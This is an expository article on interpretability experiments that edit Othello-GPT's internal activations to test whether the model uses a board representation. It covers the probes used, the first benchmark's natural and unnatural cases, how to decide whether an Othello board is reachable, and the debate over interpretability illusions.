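# Interventional test sets for board-state representations in sequence models

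## What does it mean to test a model's internal board by editing it?

An interventional test of a board-state representation is an experiment on a neural network that has learned a board game only from lists of moves. While the network runs, researchers change some of its internal numbers to encode a slightly different position from the one the moves lead to, then look at what it predicts next. Predictions that fit the altered position better than the real one are evidence that the network uses something like a board to predict moves.

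The dispute behind these tests is about language models in general. A model that continues a sequence well may have learned the process that generates such sequences, or it may have memorised many correlations between their parts, often called surface statistics. These two explanations are easier to tell apart in a board game, because researchers can write down the full generating process. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) chose Othello for *Emergent World Representations* because it is simpler than chess but still has far too many possible games to memorise. Many later tests reuse their network, Othello-GPT.

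### The game

Othello is a two-player game on an 8×8 board, with columns labelled A to H and rows numbered 1 to 8 from the top. Each disc is black on one side and white on the other. White starts with discs on D4 and E5, Black starts with discs on E4 and D5, and Black moves first. Under the World Othello Federation's *Official rules for the game Othello*, a player must place a disc so that one or more of the opponent's discs lie in an unbroken straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, which researchers call flanking. The line may be horizontal, vertical or diagonal, and one move may flank discs along several lines. Every flanked disc flips to the mover's colour, but discs never leave their squares. A player must move if a legal move is available and otherwise forfeits the turn. The game ends when neither player can move.

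Black can therefore open only at C4, D3, E6 or F5. Suppose Black plays C4. The white disc on D4 now lies between black discs on C4 and E4, so it turns black, and White is left with only the disc on E5. White's only legal moves are then C3, which flanks D4, C5, which flanks D5, and E3, which flanks E4.

The transcript of this game so far is just "C4". It does not record the flip on D4, or even that the disc on C4 is black. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) sort illegal moves into three kinds: those on an occupied square, those that flank nothing, and those that would be legal only for the other player. Only the first kind can be identified directly from a transcript. Identifying the others requires knowing the current colour of the discs, which may have changed many times since they were placed.

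### The model

Othello-GPT is a transformer, the type of network behind today's large language models. A transformer takes a sequence of tokens (here, moves) and replaces each with a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, components called attention heads bring in information from earlier positions in the sequence, and a small network called a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, processes the result. Both add their output to the vector that was already there. In simplified form, the description that Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, give of one layer is

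$$x_{\text{mid}} = x + \sum_h \text{Att}_h(x), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}}).$$

An activation is the vector at one position in the transcript after one layer. After the last layer, a final step turns the activation at the latest move into a probability for each possible next move. Information flows only forwards along the transcript, so anything the model has computed about the current board can affect the prediction only if it reaches that last activation.

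Othello-GPT has eight layers, activations of 512 numbers, and 60 move tokens, one for every square except the four that start with discs on them. The tokens don't encode which squares are neighbours, such as C4 and C5. Li and colleagues trained the model only to predict the next move, using 20 million computer-generated games of random legal moves. Because the moves are chosen without strategy, the best prediction spreads all the probability over the legal moves.

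The trained model almost always predicts a legal move. On games it had not seen, its likeliest move was illegal in 0.01% of positions, against 93.29% for the same network before training. A second version, trained on four-fifths of a set of about 140,000 games between human players, erred in 5.17%. To check for memorised transcripts, Li and colleagues also removed every game that opened with C4 (C5 in their notation, which mirrors the official one), a quarter of the game tree, and trained a new model on the rest. Its error rate was 0.02%. This makes memorised transcripts an unlikely explanation, but the model could still have memorised boards, because different move orders can lead to the same board.

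Later work has confirmed the result but found conditions in which it is weaker. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models of various designs on the same data, and all of them had illegal-move rates below 0.1%. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, ran the original network on 1,000 fresh random games. Its top prediction was legal in 99.94% of positions, but in only 98.67% of those that follow a forfeited turn, which the transcript does not mark. Cao and colleagues added up the probability the model gives to all illegal moves, rather than checking only its top prediction, and found that the total grows as the game goes on, reaching 7.1% at move 58.

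### Reading the board

Legal predictions do not show how the model arrives at them. To study the model's activations, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the contents of a square from an activation. They run the model on many games, pair each activation with the true board at that moment, fit the probe on most of the pairs and test it on the rest. They never give the model the true boards or change its weights.

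A linear probe computes one weighted sum of the 512 numbers for each possible answer and picks the answer with the largest sum. When the answers were "black", "white" and "empty", the error rate of these probes was at least 20.4% at every layer. Probes on a network with random weights had an error rate of 26.7%, so training seemed to lower the error by only about six points. Li and colleagues then tried probes with a hidden layer, which can combine the numbers in nonlinear ways. The error fell to 1.7%, but stayed above 25% on the random network. They concluded that the model represents the board, but in an essentially nonlinear form.

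About a year later, Nanda and colleagues overturned that conclusion by keeping the linear probe and changing the labels. They replaced "black" and "white" with "mine" and "yours", relative to the player about to move, and accuracy rose to 99.6%.

Renaming the colours matters because it changes whether a linear probe can read the board. Suppose one number in the activation is +1 when D4 holds a disc of the player to move, and −1 when it holds an opponent's disc. With Black to move, +1 means a black disc; one turn later it means a white one. To recover the colour, a probe must multiply this number by a second one that records whose turn it is. A weighted sum of the two numbers cannot reproduce their product, but a probe with a hidden layer can. The two-layer probes of 2022 had probably learned to do this multiplication on top of a representation that was already linear. Relative labels are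 also simpler for a network that has to predict both sides' moves, since the same rules apply to each. Nanda and colleagues take the episode as a warning against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a model.

Garg has since asked how much of each score a probe could get without any real tracking of the board. Garg compares the probe with a baseline that receives no activations, only a summary of the moves that includes who placed each disc and how long ago. The baseline does not compute which discs get flipped.

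| Probe | Labels | Accuracy as first reported | Accuracy in Garg's re-run | Baseline without flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 79.6% | 74.5% | 80% |
| With hidden layer | black, white, empty | 98.3% | 89.2% | 80% |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | 99.6% | 98.6% | 81% |

The re-run used fewer training positions per square than the original work, so its figures are on the low side. The first row is still no evidence of a board, because knowing who played where does as well or better. The last row is strong evidence that the activations encode the effect of flips. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) again reached 99% with linear probes and relative labels in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*.

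### A readable board and a used one

A probe can succeed for reasons that have little to do with how the model picks its moves. The probe may compute the board itself from simpler facts in the activations, a doubt that the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises about the two-layer probes. Linear probes have much less room to do this, but even if the board they find is in the activations, the model's predictions may not depend on it, because training can leave information in an activation that no later layer uses. This is why Nanda and colleagues call probing correlational. Garg, whose baselines make it possible to interpret probe scores more exactly, makes the same reservation.

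*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains the Othello findings with an analogy. While you play Othello, a caller who cannot see your board keeps announcing legal moves. You go to look and find black and white seeds arranged in a grid that matches your game exactly. You would naturally infer that the caller consults the seeds, but they could be a record the caller never looks at. To find out, you could replace one black seed with a white one, say nothing, and listen to the next call.

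A comparison that doesn't edit the internal board can still give some evidence about whether the model uses it. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) derives three sets of moves from the same transcript: those legal on the true board, those legal on the board that a probe reads out, and those the model gives more than a minimum probability. The overlap between the second and third sets indicates how well the probe's board matches the model's behaviour. A poor match would count against the idea that the model relies on that board, but a good match is weaker evidence for it, because a model that is nearly always right will agree with any accurate probe, whether or not it uses the board that the probe reads out.

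An intervention separates the effect of the model's internal board from the effect of the move history. Researchers edit the activation so that the probe decodes a different board, leave the transcript unchanged, and let the model finish its computation. The move history still implies the old position, and only the edited activation represents the new one. If researchers changed a move instead, the board and the history would change together, and a model that had only memorised which moves tend to follow which others could adapt as easily as one with an internal board.

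There are two common ways to make the edit. Li and colleagues run the training of the probe in reverse. Ordinarily the activation stays fixed and the probe's weights change until its answer is right; here the weights stay fixed and the activation $x$ changes, in small steps of size $\alpha$, until the probe reports the target board $B'$:

$$x' \leftarrow x - \alpha \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(p(x), B')}{\partial x},$$

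where $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the probe's answer $p(x)$ is from $B'$. Nanda and colleagues need only an addition. A linear probe supplies a direction in activation space for "this square is mine", and they add a multiple of it to the activation. Here the relative labels pay off a second time, since there is no single direction for "black" that would serve on both players' turns.

The edit usually has to be repeated at several layers. It changes only the activation at the latest move, and the activations at earlier moves still carry information about the real game, which the next layer can bring back in. Li and colleagues traced a case in which they flipped a disc at one layer and the probe's output returned to the original colour one layer later. Further edits at later layers stopped this reversal. Starting too late also fails, because too few layers remain to work out new moves from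 the edited board. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, compare the board to notes on scratch paper that several layers write and read at the same time. They also point out that editing a single layer had some effect in the original experiment. If the effect had appeared only when every layer was edited, it would look more like forcing the output than changing the model's representation of the board.

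### One test case, from transcript to verdict

A test case consists of a transcript, a square and new contents for that square. In a test case based on the opening from earlier, for example, the transcript is "C4", the square is D4, and the new contents are a white disc in place of the black one.

It is White's turn, so the black disc on D4 counts as "yours". As the model processes the transcript, the researcher pushes the activation towards "mine" for that square, at a chosen layer and every later one. Separately, an ordinary program applies the rules of Othello to the target board and lists White's legal moves.

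| | Black discs | White discs | White's legal moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real board | C4, D4, D5, E4 | E5 | C3, C5, E3 |
| Target board | C4, D5, E4 | D4, E5 | B4, C5, D6, E3, F4 |

One move has become illegal and three have become legal. Since the target board allows five moves, the scorer takes the model's five likeliest predictions. If they are B4, C5, D6, E3 and F4, in any order, the edit has succeeded completely. If C3 is still among them, at least one legal move is missing, so the case has at least two errors.

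The edit does not specify any of these moves. To predict B4, the model has to combine the new white disc on D4 with the black disc on C4 and the empty square beyond it, both of which were left unedited. If the model did not use the board encoded in its activations, the probe would show a white disc on D4, but the predictions would stay at C3, C5 and E3. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the predictions did follow the edit, with well under one error per case on average.

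However, how much a success proves depends on the case. Suppose the researcher had removed the disc on C4 instead. White's legal moves would still be C3, C5 and E3, so a model that ignored the edit would get a perfect score. Lee and colleagues therefore accept a target board only if its legal moves differ from the original board's.

The flip on D4 passes that check. No game of Othello can produce the target board, because Black's first move always flips a disc and here the disc on C4 has flipped nothing. A model that had only memorised which moves go with which boards would have no entry for this one, so success would be evidence against memorisation, whereas success on a board that is common in training would not. However, this case cannot distinguish a complete board of 64 squares from a few facts about the squares around D4, because every move whose legality changes lies within two squares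 of the edit. To distinguish them, a test set needs positions in which the edited disc decides whether a move on the far side of the board is legal.

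## How was the first benchmark built, and what did it find?

Li and colleagues built the first benchmark to test whether Othello-GPT's predictions depend on the board state that their two-layer probes could read. It has 2,000 cases, each of which changes a single square. The cases are split evenly into a natural subset, whose target boards can arise through legal play, and an unnatural subset, whose target boards cannot. Li and colleagues meant the unnatural subset to be the more demanding test, since none of its target boards could have appeared in training.

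### Choosing the cases

An intervention could in principle change a square to either colour or to empty, but Nanda and colleagues, who used the same set-up a year later, write that Li and colleagues only flipped discs.

Li and colleagues do not say which games the transcripts come from, how long the transcripts are, how they picked the square to edit, or whether they discarded edits that leave the legal moves unchanged. They also give no method for showing that a board is unreachable, which requires ruling out every legal game that might lead to it.

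The README for their public code, othello_world, does not fill these gaps. The copy in *othello-gpt-probing*, a later version of the repository with additions for training linear probes, refers users to a notebook where they can choose a model, a board and the squares to edit. It has no instructions for drawing the 2,000 cases. The missing details matter most for the comparison between the two subsets, which isolates the effect of reachability only if the subsets are otherwise alike.

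### Changing one square

Othello-GPT computes one activation for each move at each of its eight layers, so a transcript of 20 moves produces 160 activations. Li and colleagues edit activations only at the latest move, where the model makes its prediction. In the version that worked best, they edit five of the eight activations at that move. Information flows only forwards along the transcript, so the other 155 do not change.

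Editing the activations at earlier moves as well would be hard to do consistently. Those activations encode earlier states of the board, so the researchers would need a whole history leading to the target board, which doesn't exist for an unnatural case.

At each layer they edit, Li and colleagues use the probe trained on that layer. Given an activation $x$, the probe assigns a probability to each possible content of each square. Call the target square $s$ and its desired contents $b$. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the probe gives to $b$, so it is large when the probe is confident of something else. For a single square, the editing rule from the previous section becomes

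$$x' \leftarrow x + \alpha \frac{\partial}{\partial x} \log p_s(b \mid x).$$

Each step moves the activation a little in the direction that most increases this probability. After several steps, the next layer processes the edited activation, and the procedure repeats on that layer's output. Li and colleagues report that the method is robust to the choice of optimiser, step size $\alpha$ and number of steps.

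One risk is that the edit changes more than the target square. The same 512 numbers encode all 64 squares, so a push that turns one disc white might also alter what the probe reads elsewhere. To guard against this, Li and colleagues tried adding a penalty to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p_s(b \mid x) \; - \; \beta \sum_{r \neq s} \log p_r(B_r \mid x).$$

Here $B_r$ is the real content of square $r$. The second term grows when the probe assigns lower probability to the real contents of the 63 squares that should stay the same, and $\beta$ sets the term's weight.

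The penalty did not clearly help. Without it, the model made an average of 0.22 errors per case, by the measure defined below. Of the nine values of $\beta$ tested from 0.1 to 0.9, only 0.3 gave a lower average, 0.19. The neighbouring values gave much higher averages, 0.77 at 0.2 (the highest of all) and 0.51 at 0.4, which suggests that the improvement at 0.3 was luck. These figures count mistakes in the predicted moves, not changes in the probe's readings, so they don't show whether the edits left other squares alone.

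### Choosing the layers

Li and colleagues expected an edit at a single layer to be ineffective, because the next layer can restore the original disc from the activations at earlier moves. In the example they traced, layer 6 undid an edit made after layer 5.

Nanda and colleagues also found that they had to edit enough layers before the predictions changed, and they offer two explanations. The first, given above, is that the model is only continuing its ordinary calculation of the board. The second is that the edit itself triggers self-repair, a response sometimes seen in language models in which later components compensate for a disturbance in an earlier one. Li and colleagues' example is consistent with both explanations.

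Li and colleagues got their best results by starting the edit at layer 4 and repeating it at every layer through the eighth. They argue that starting earlier is risky because the first layers have not yet formed a reliable representation of the board. Their probes misclassified 11.3% of squares after layer 1, but only 3.4% after layer 4. An edit guided by the less accurate probe may well push the activation in a useless direction. This problem may be specific to their method, though. Nanda and colleagues, who add a fixed vector instead of following a gradient, describe doing so at every layer and report errors at least as low.

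When edits start at a late layer, the model has too few layers left to compute the new legal moves, even though the target board can be decoded with the probe. To check whether a move flanks any pieces, the model has to combine the contents of several squares. After the last layer, each move's score is just a weighted sum of the activation, which cannot check such a combination. The model must therefore have done this check earlier, using the unedited board.

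Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, found direct evidence of this by editing their own eight-layer model one layer at a time. They picked two possible next moves, ran the model on a transcript ending with the second, and changed the activation so that a linear probe read the board as if the first had been played instead. Then they measured how closely the model's scores for the following move resembled its scores when the first move is actually played. On average over 50 games, the edits worked best in the middle layers and seemed to have no effect in the last two, even though linear probes there read 99.5% of squares correctly.

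Their success in the middle layers also shows that a single edit can sometimes be enough. This conflicts less with Li and colleagues' expectation than it might appear, because the similarity between two sets of scores can increase with a partial shift, while complete success in the benchmark requires every legal move to rank above every illegal one.

Hazineh and colleagues also tested a model with only one layer. It encoded the board linearly, but editing that encoding did not change its predictions as expected, so they concluded that the model does not use the board. However, the edits came after the only layer, so the result would have been the same if the model had used the board within that layer.

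It is hard to tell from Li and colleagues' figures how much the starting layer matters. In the penalty experiment, they report an error of 0.22 on what they call the factual benchmark, with edits starting at layer 5, which they describe as the best choice. This benchmark is presumably the natural subset, but elsewhere they give layer 4 as the best start for that subset, with an error of 0.12. Either starting one layer later nearly doubles the error, or the two figures come from different versions of the experiment.

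### Scores

To score a case, Li and colleagues compare two sets of moves. Let $M$ be the set of moves that are legal on the target board, and $N$ the number of moves in it. Let $T$ be the $N$ moves to which the edited model gives the highest probability. The top-N error is the number of moves that appear in one set but not the other:

$$\text{error} = |T \setminus M| + |M \setminus T|.$$

The first term counts illegal moves that the model ranks too high, and the second counts legal moves that it misses. The null baseline is the error of the unedited model's predictions, measured against the same target board. The averages over each subset, with edits from layer 4 onwards, were as follows.

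| Subset | Null baseline | Error after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Unnatural | 2.59 | 0.06 |

The edits removed about 96% of the error on the natural subset and 98% on the unnatural one. Most cases had no errors. Every illegal move in $T$ takes the place of a legal one, so an imperfect case has at least two errors. With an average of 0.12 errors per case, at most about 60 cases in 1,000 were imperfect. For the unnatural subset, the limit is about 30.

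These results are hard to explain as a side effect of disturbing the network. An edit that only damaged the model's computation would make its predictions worse in general, and we would not expect them to match the legal moves of one particular board.

Li and colleagues report results for the starting layer that did best on the benchmark, rather than one chosen in advance using other positions. Choosing the best of only eight layers could make the errors look somewhat smaller than they would be on new cases, but it could hardly account for a reduction of more than twentyfold. The main result also held up in a test by Nanda and colleagues, who used 1,000 flips and report an error of 0.12 for the gradient method against a null baseline of 2.723.

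### Why were the unnatural cases not harder?

Li and colleagues had expected the unreachable boards to be the harder test, yet the error on them was half the error on reachable boards. They take the low error as evidence that the model uses its board representation, but do not discuss why the error was lower than on reachable boards.

Reachability may make no difference to the model. If the model stores the contents of each square separately and checks each line for flanked discs, it doesn't need information about whether the whole position could arise. An unreachable target board also differs from a position in a real game by only one disc, and most of its lines could occur in ordinary play. Many of the natural boards would be new to the model too, because beyond the opening, Othello has far more reachable positions than 20 million games can contain.

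Another experiment by Li and colleagues supports this picture. They took the model's most likely move in a position, edited one square at a time and recorded how far the probability of that move fell. In the examples they show for the model trained on random games, the squares with large effects are almost exactly those that make the move legal. For the model trained on human games, many other squares also matter, as we would expect if it has learned some strategy. Reachability might therefore matter more for that model.

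However, a model that is indifferent to reachability should do equally well on both subsets, and this one did twice as well on the unnatural one. Something else must explain the gap, possibly chance. The averages correspond to about 60 wrongly included moves in the natural subset and 30 in the unnatural one. If these mistakes were independent, chance would produce a split at least this uneven only about twice in a thousand comparisons. But one failed edit can spoil several moves at once, which makes chance more plausible, and Li and colleagues give no margin of error for these averages. The gap of 0.06 between the subsets is also smaller than the effect of a minor change to the method, since raising $\beta$ from 0 to 0.1 increased the error by 0.09.

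The subsets may also come from different stages of the game. After the first move there are always four black discs and one white, and after the second there are always three of each, so changing the colour of any disc at either point produces a board that legal play cannot reach. Positions this early could appear in the unnatural subset but not in the natural one. Unless Li and colleagues matched the subsets by move number, the unnatural cases could therefore be earlier on average.

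Earlier cases may be easier. Hazineh and colleagues found that their edits worked best early in the game, and they suggest that the model relies more on surface statistics towards the end. Nanda and colleagues found a much smaller difference. When they edited only after move 30, they measured an error of 0.112 against a null baseline of 1.988, compared with 0.10 against 2.723 in their main experiment. If half of the cases in the main experiment also came from after move 30, the earlier half would have an average error of about 0.09. That difference is too small to halve the error, even if one subset contained only early positions and the other only late ones. However, Nanda and colleagues edited by vector addition, and the gradient method may be more sensitive to the stage of the game.

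The number of legal moves could affect the number of errors independently of the stage. The model has to rank every legal move above every illegal one, and a small disturbance to the probabilities is more likely to push a legal move out of the top ranks when the target board has twelve legal moves than when it has two. If the unnatural boards allowed fewer moves on average, they would produce fewer errors even if the edits worked equally well.

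The null baselines help rule out another explanation, that the unnatural edits required smaller changes to the model's predictions. Because the unedited model nearly always predicts the legal moves of the real board, its error on the target board reflects how much the edit should change those predictions. This baseline is only 3% lower for the unnatural subset, while the error after the edit is 50% lower. The similar baselines also make it unlikely that one subset comes mostly from the first half of the game and the other mostly from the second, since Nanda and colleagues' baseline fell so far after move 30. There could still be a smaller imbalance, such as a cluster of opening positions among the unnatural cases, or a difference in the number of legal moves. The published results give only one average per subset, with no breakdown by move number or by $N$, so they are not enough to distinguish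 these possibilities from each other or from chance.

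## What makes a test position natural or unnatural?

Li and colleagues call a test case natural if legal play can reach its target board. Reachability doesn't guarantee that the target board fits the transcript or that the edited activation resembles those the model computes in real games, though readers could easily take "natural" to imply both.

The Othello games C4, C3, E6, C5 and C4, C5, E6, C3 differ only in the order of White's two moves. Both fill the same squares and leave Black to move, but D4 ends up white in the first game and black in the second. In the first, White's C3 flips D4. In the second, Black has already taken E5 when White plays C3, so White has no disc at the far end of the diagonal through D4, and D4 stays black.

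Now suppose a researcher gives the model the first transcript and flips one disc.

| Board | Black discs | White discs | Black's legal moves | Reachable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real board | D5, E4, E5, E6 | C3, C4, C5, D4 | B2, B3, B4, B5, D3 | Yes |
| D4 flipped | D4, D5, E4, E5, E6 | C3, C4, C5 | B2, B3, B4, B5, B6 | Yes, by the second game |
| C4 flipped | C4, D5, E4, E5, E6 | C3, C5, D4 | B2, B5, C2, C6, D3 | No |

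The D4 flip is a natural case and the C4 flip an unnatural one under Li and colleagues' definition. In both cases, however, the transcript leads to a different board from the target, and the edit may produce an activation unlike any from a real game.

### Which edits give reachable boards?

A player who places a disc must flank at least one opposing disc, so the move always leaves that player with three or more discs in a row. These are the new disc, those it flips, and the one at the far end. White has just moved, but if C4 is flipped to black, White's remaining discs on C3, C5 and D4 form no such line, so the board is unreachable. The boards with C3 or C5 flipped are unreachable for the same reason. Flipping D5, E4, E5 or E6 leaves White's line from C3 to C5 intact, but those boards are still unreachable, because only two legal orders of play fill these eight squares, and they produce the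 first two boards in the table.

No flip is natural after any of the first three moves. After the first and second moves, the number of discs of each colour is fixed, so a flip always gives an unreachable board. After the third move, Black has either five or six of the seven discs, and a flip can turn one of these totals into the other. However, each set of seven occupied squares that legal play can produce has only one possible arrangement of colours, so every flip still gives an unreachable board. From the fourth move on, different orders of play can fill the same squares and leave different colours on them.

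Erasing a disc is a different matter, because it changes the number of discs but not the player to move. The game starts with four discs, and each move adds one. If there are $n$ discs on the board and the players have forfeited $p$ turns, then

$$\text{Black is to move} \iff n + p \text{ is even}.$$

Erasing a disc lowers $n$ by one and filling an empty square raises it by one, so after either edit $p$ would have to change from even to odd or the reverse. If neither player has forfeited a turn in the real game, the target board is reachable only through another game in which someone has. Such games exist, even quite early. Takizawa's exhaustive search of the opening phase, in *The maximum number of legal moves of Othello in reachable positions*, found that up to two forfeited turns can occur by the time the board goes from 17 discs to 18. But one of these games would have to arrive at exactly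 the target board. If the researcher erases a disc from D4, D5, E4 or E5, no game leads to the target, because those squares are full from the start and discs never leave the board.

Lee and colleagues check their target boards with a much weaker test. They flip or empty a random occupied square and require the resulting board to be "legal", meaning that it has no disconnected islands of discs. Reachable boards always pass, because each new disc touches a disc that it flanks and discs never leave the board. But many unreachable boards also pass, including the one with C4 flipped. The test can never reject a flip, because a flip leaves the same squares occupied. It can reject an erasure only if the missing disc was the sole link between two groups, so most erasures that the counting argument rules out would presumably pass.

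A slightly stricter test, which takes almost no extra computation, checks that every disc outside the four central squares is at the end of a straight run of at least three occupied squares. This must hold because each of those discs flanked at least one opposing disc when a player placed it. The test catches some erasures that leave the board connected, though it can't detect flips either.

Reachability is hard to separate from the stage of the game and the type of edit. If researchers generate edits at random and sort them by reachability, the natural group will consist mostly of flips from after the opening. The unnatural group will contain all the flips from the first three moves and nearly all the erasures and fillings. A difference in error between the groups could therefore come from the stage of the game or the type of edit instead of reachability. Li and colleagues apparently used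 only flips, which rules out the type of edit as an explanation but not the stage of the game.

The D4 and C4 flips in the four-move example suggest a fairer comparison, because they start from the same transcript, with the same number of discs and the same player to move, and both target boards allow five moves. They still differ in how many legal moves they replace, one for D4 and two for C4.

### How hard is it to decide?

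A single game that leads to a board proves that the board is reachable, but proving it unreachable requires ruling out every game that might lead to it. The simple tests above are inconclusive for most boards.

Listing all reachable Othello boards is infeasible. *Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023) puts the number of possible positions at roughly $10^{28}$ and possible games at roughly $10^{58}$. *Semi-Strongly solved* (Takizawa, 2024) reports that even on a 6×6 board, an attempt to list the reachable positions ran out of storage after more than four trillion.

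Working backwards from a single board is more practical. A program lists every position that could have come immediately before the target, then every position that could have come before those, and so on. The number of candidates grows quickly because the program must consider every disc that might have been placed last and every combination of discs it might have flipped. In the study of legal moves, Takizawa shortened the search by first storing all 19,785,690 reachable positions with 15 discs and at least one legal move, counting mirror images and rotations as one. The backward search could then stop at 15 discs and look for a match among the stored positions. The search also dropped any position whose discs were not all connected.

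Takizawa applied this method to more than 1,000 boards that a solver had constructed to have at least 33 legal moves, and none was reachable. Boards with that many legal moves can have only 26 to 31 discs, so the search had to undo at most 16 placements. A board from late in the game would require undoing many more.

Another approach from the same study was to write the rules of a whole game as a logical formula and give it to a SAT solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true. Within 24 hours, the solver found a reachable board with 33 legal moves and proved that none has 34. A researcher could presumably fix the final board in the formula and use the solver to check whether any game leads to it, although the time needed might vary greatly between boards.

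According to the survey *Playing Games with Algorithms*, determining who wins from a given Othello position on an n×n board is PSPACE-complete, which places it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. This result doesn't establish how hard it is to determine whether the position could have arisen in a game.

### Reachable boards that the model has never seen

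Li and colleagues describe their unnatural subset as "far from anything encountered in the training distribution". Unreachable boards are absent from the training games, but so are most reachable boards, while a few reachable ones are extremely common.

The board with D4 flipped is one of the common ones. If both players choose evenly among their legal moves, the chance of the game C4, C5, E6, C3 is

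$$\frac{1}{4} \times \frac{1}{3} \times \frac{1}{5} \times \frac{1}{3} = \frac{1}{180}.$$

In 20 million random games, this board would come up about 110,000 times, so a model that had only memorised the legal moves for common boards could pass the test. But 20 million games contain at most 1.2 billion of the $10^{28}$ possible positions, so success on a natural position from the middle of the game is evidence that the model isn't relying on memorised boards, much as success on an unreachable board is.

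Which positions are common also depends on the training games. Li and colleagues' second model learned from about 112,000 games between human players, who presumably played to win. Those games contain fewer than seven million positions, many of them from openings that good players favour. Random play can reach a board through a string of blunders that no serious player would make, and such a board might be no closer to this model's training data than an unreachable one. Conversely, a board reached by a long sequence of expert moves would be unusual for a model trained on random games, because random play is very unlikely to produce that sequence.

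A test of how a model handles unfamiliar boards would be better if it estimated how often each board occurs in the model's training data. Reachability is a crude substitute because it groups a board that occurs 100,000 times with a reachable board that never occurs.

### The transcript still describes the old board

When the researcher flips D4 in the example, some game would have produced the target board, but the model received a different game. In its transcript, White plays C3 before C5, and under the rules those four moves leave a white disc on D4. Every test case, natural or unnatural, has this conflict between the transcript and the target board, because if the two agreed there would be nothing to edit.

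This conflict makes the test informative, but it also allows later layers to restore the original disc. Choosing a reachable target doesn't prevent this, because the model never receives the alternative game that would lead to that position.

The transcript contradicts some edits more directly than others. Li and colleagues point out that whether a square is occupied is a linear function of the input, because a square outside the centre is full if its token has appeared. Erasing the disc on C5 therefore contradicts the list of moves directly, whereas flipping D4 contradicts only the result of a calculation over several moves. Flipping the disc just placed falls in between, because the model can identify that disc as the opponent's without tracking any flips, provided nobody has forfeited a turn. If the model more easily restores squares whose contents follow directly from the transcript,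 edits to those squares should fail more often, whether or not the edited position is reachable.

In one experiment, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu nearly avoided the reachability problem by swapping one legal last move for another, which guaranteed that every target position was reachable. However, the transcript still ended with the original move, so it didn't match the edited position.

### Activations outside the normal range

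Each Othello-GPT activation is a list of 512 numbers, and real games produce only some of the possible lists. Researchers can read a target board from an edited activation even if no transcript would produce that activation. Later layers then receive numbers unlike any in training, and might respond in ways they never do in ordinary play.

Editing an activation to encode an unreachable board almost unavoidably makes it unrealistic, because no legal game leads to that board and so, if the model tracks boards accurately, none produces an activation that encodes it. A reachable target makes a realistic activation possible, but the edit may still fail to produce one. A researcher might add too large a multiple of the probe's direction, giving a stronger signal for "D4 is mine" than any real game does. Even an edit of the right size changes only what the probe measures. If the activation also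 records which discs White has just flipped, for example, that information will still describe the original game.

For example, suppose an activation has only two numbers and real activations fill a circle of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both real. Taking the first number from one and the second from the other gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle, about 1.41 from its centre. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, use this example and prove that the same thing can happen for any shape of region except a box lined up with the axes. They also measured three common editing methods in real language models, including adding a fixed vector, and found that all three pushed activations away from their normal distribution.

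Whether a departure from normal activations matters depends on how the later layers respond to it. Grant and colleagues call a departure harmless if the later computation ignores it, and pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on normal inputs but affects the output after an edit. They construct a small network that classifies inputs as A or B, and add the average difference between the two classes to each of two B inputs. The network classifies both edited inputs as A, but for one of them the result depends entirely on a unit that is inactive for every real A and B. A researcher who looked only at the output would conclude that the edit had worked as intended.

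#### The dispute over "illusions"

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, had already described a version of this problem, which they call an interpretability illusion. Their simplest example is a network that copies a number $x$ to its output through three hidden units:

$$h = (x,\, 0,\, x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3.$$

The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero. The third passes the input to the output. Suppose a researcher runs the network on 1 and wants it to behave as if the input were 5. Copying the third unit from a run on 5 works. The researcher could also copy the part of the activation that lies along the direction $(1, 1, 0)$, which mixes the first two units. The hidden units then become $(3, 2, 1)$ and the output is $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$, which is the same answer,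 but it depends on the second unit, which the network never uses in a normal run.

They found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, a language model, on sentences where it must choose between two names. Copying activations along one direction inside an MLP reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7% on average. Copying all of the MLP's hidden activations did not reduce it at all, which is odd if the model stores the relevant information along that direction. When they removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the MLP's output, the reduction dropped to 13.5%.

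The effect was much smaller in the residual stream, the running vector that each layer adds to. The best direction there reduced the preference by 140.7%, enough to reverse it in most cases, and by 127.5% after a similar correction. Makelov and colleagues conclude that edits to the residual stream are less prone to the illusion. This is reassuring for the Othello experiments, where researchers edit residual-stream vectors.

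Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". Their main objection is that the correction, which removes the part of a direction that has no effect on the output, also rules out directions that everyone accepts. In the three-unit network, the third unit plainly carries the signal, yet copying along what remains of its direction after the correction gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. They also regard the result inside GPT-2's MLP as a failure to find anything, because the edit changed the model's final choice in only 4.2% of cases.

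The two groups disagree less about which activations to study than the titles suggest. Wu and colleagues write that studying how a network computes means studying variation within what they call the data-induced submanifold, the set of activations that some input can produce. Makelov and colleagues worry that an edit can produce activations outside that set. The groups still disagree about whether a pathway that such an edit activates is a misleading artefact or a real fact about the network's structure. Under either view, the pathway would be misleading evidence about whether Othello-GPT uses a board in ordinary play.

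#### How often does it happen?

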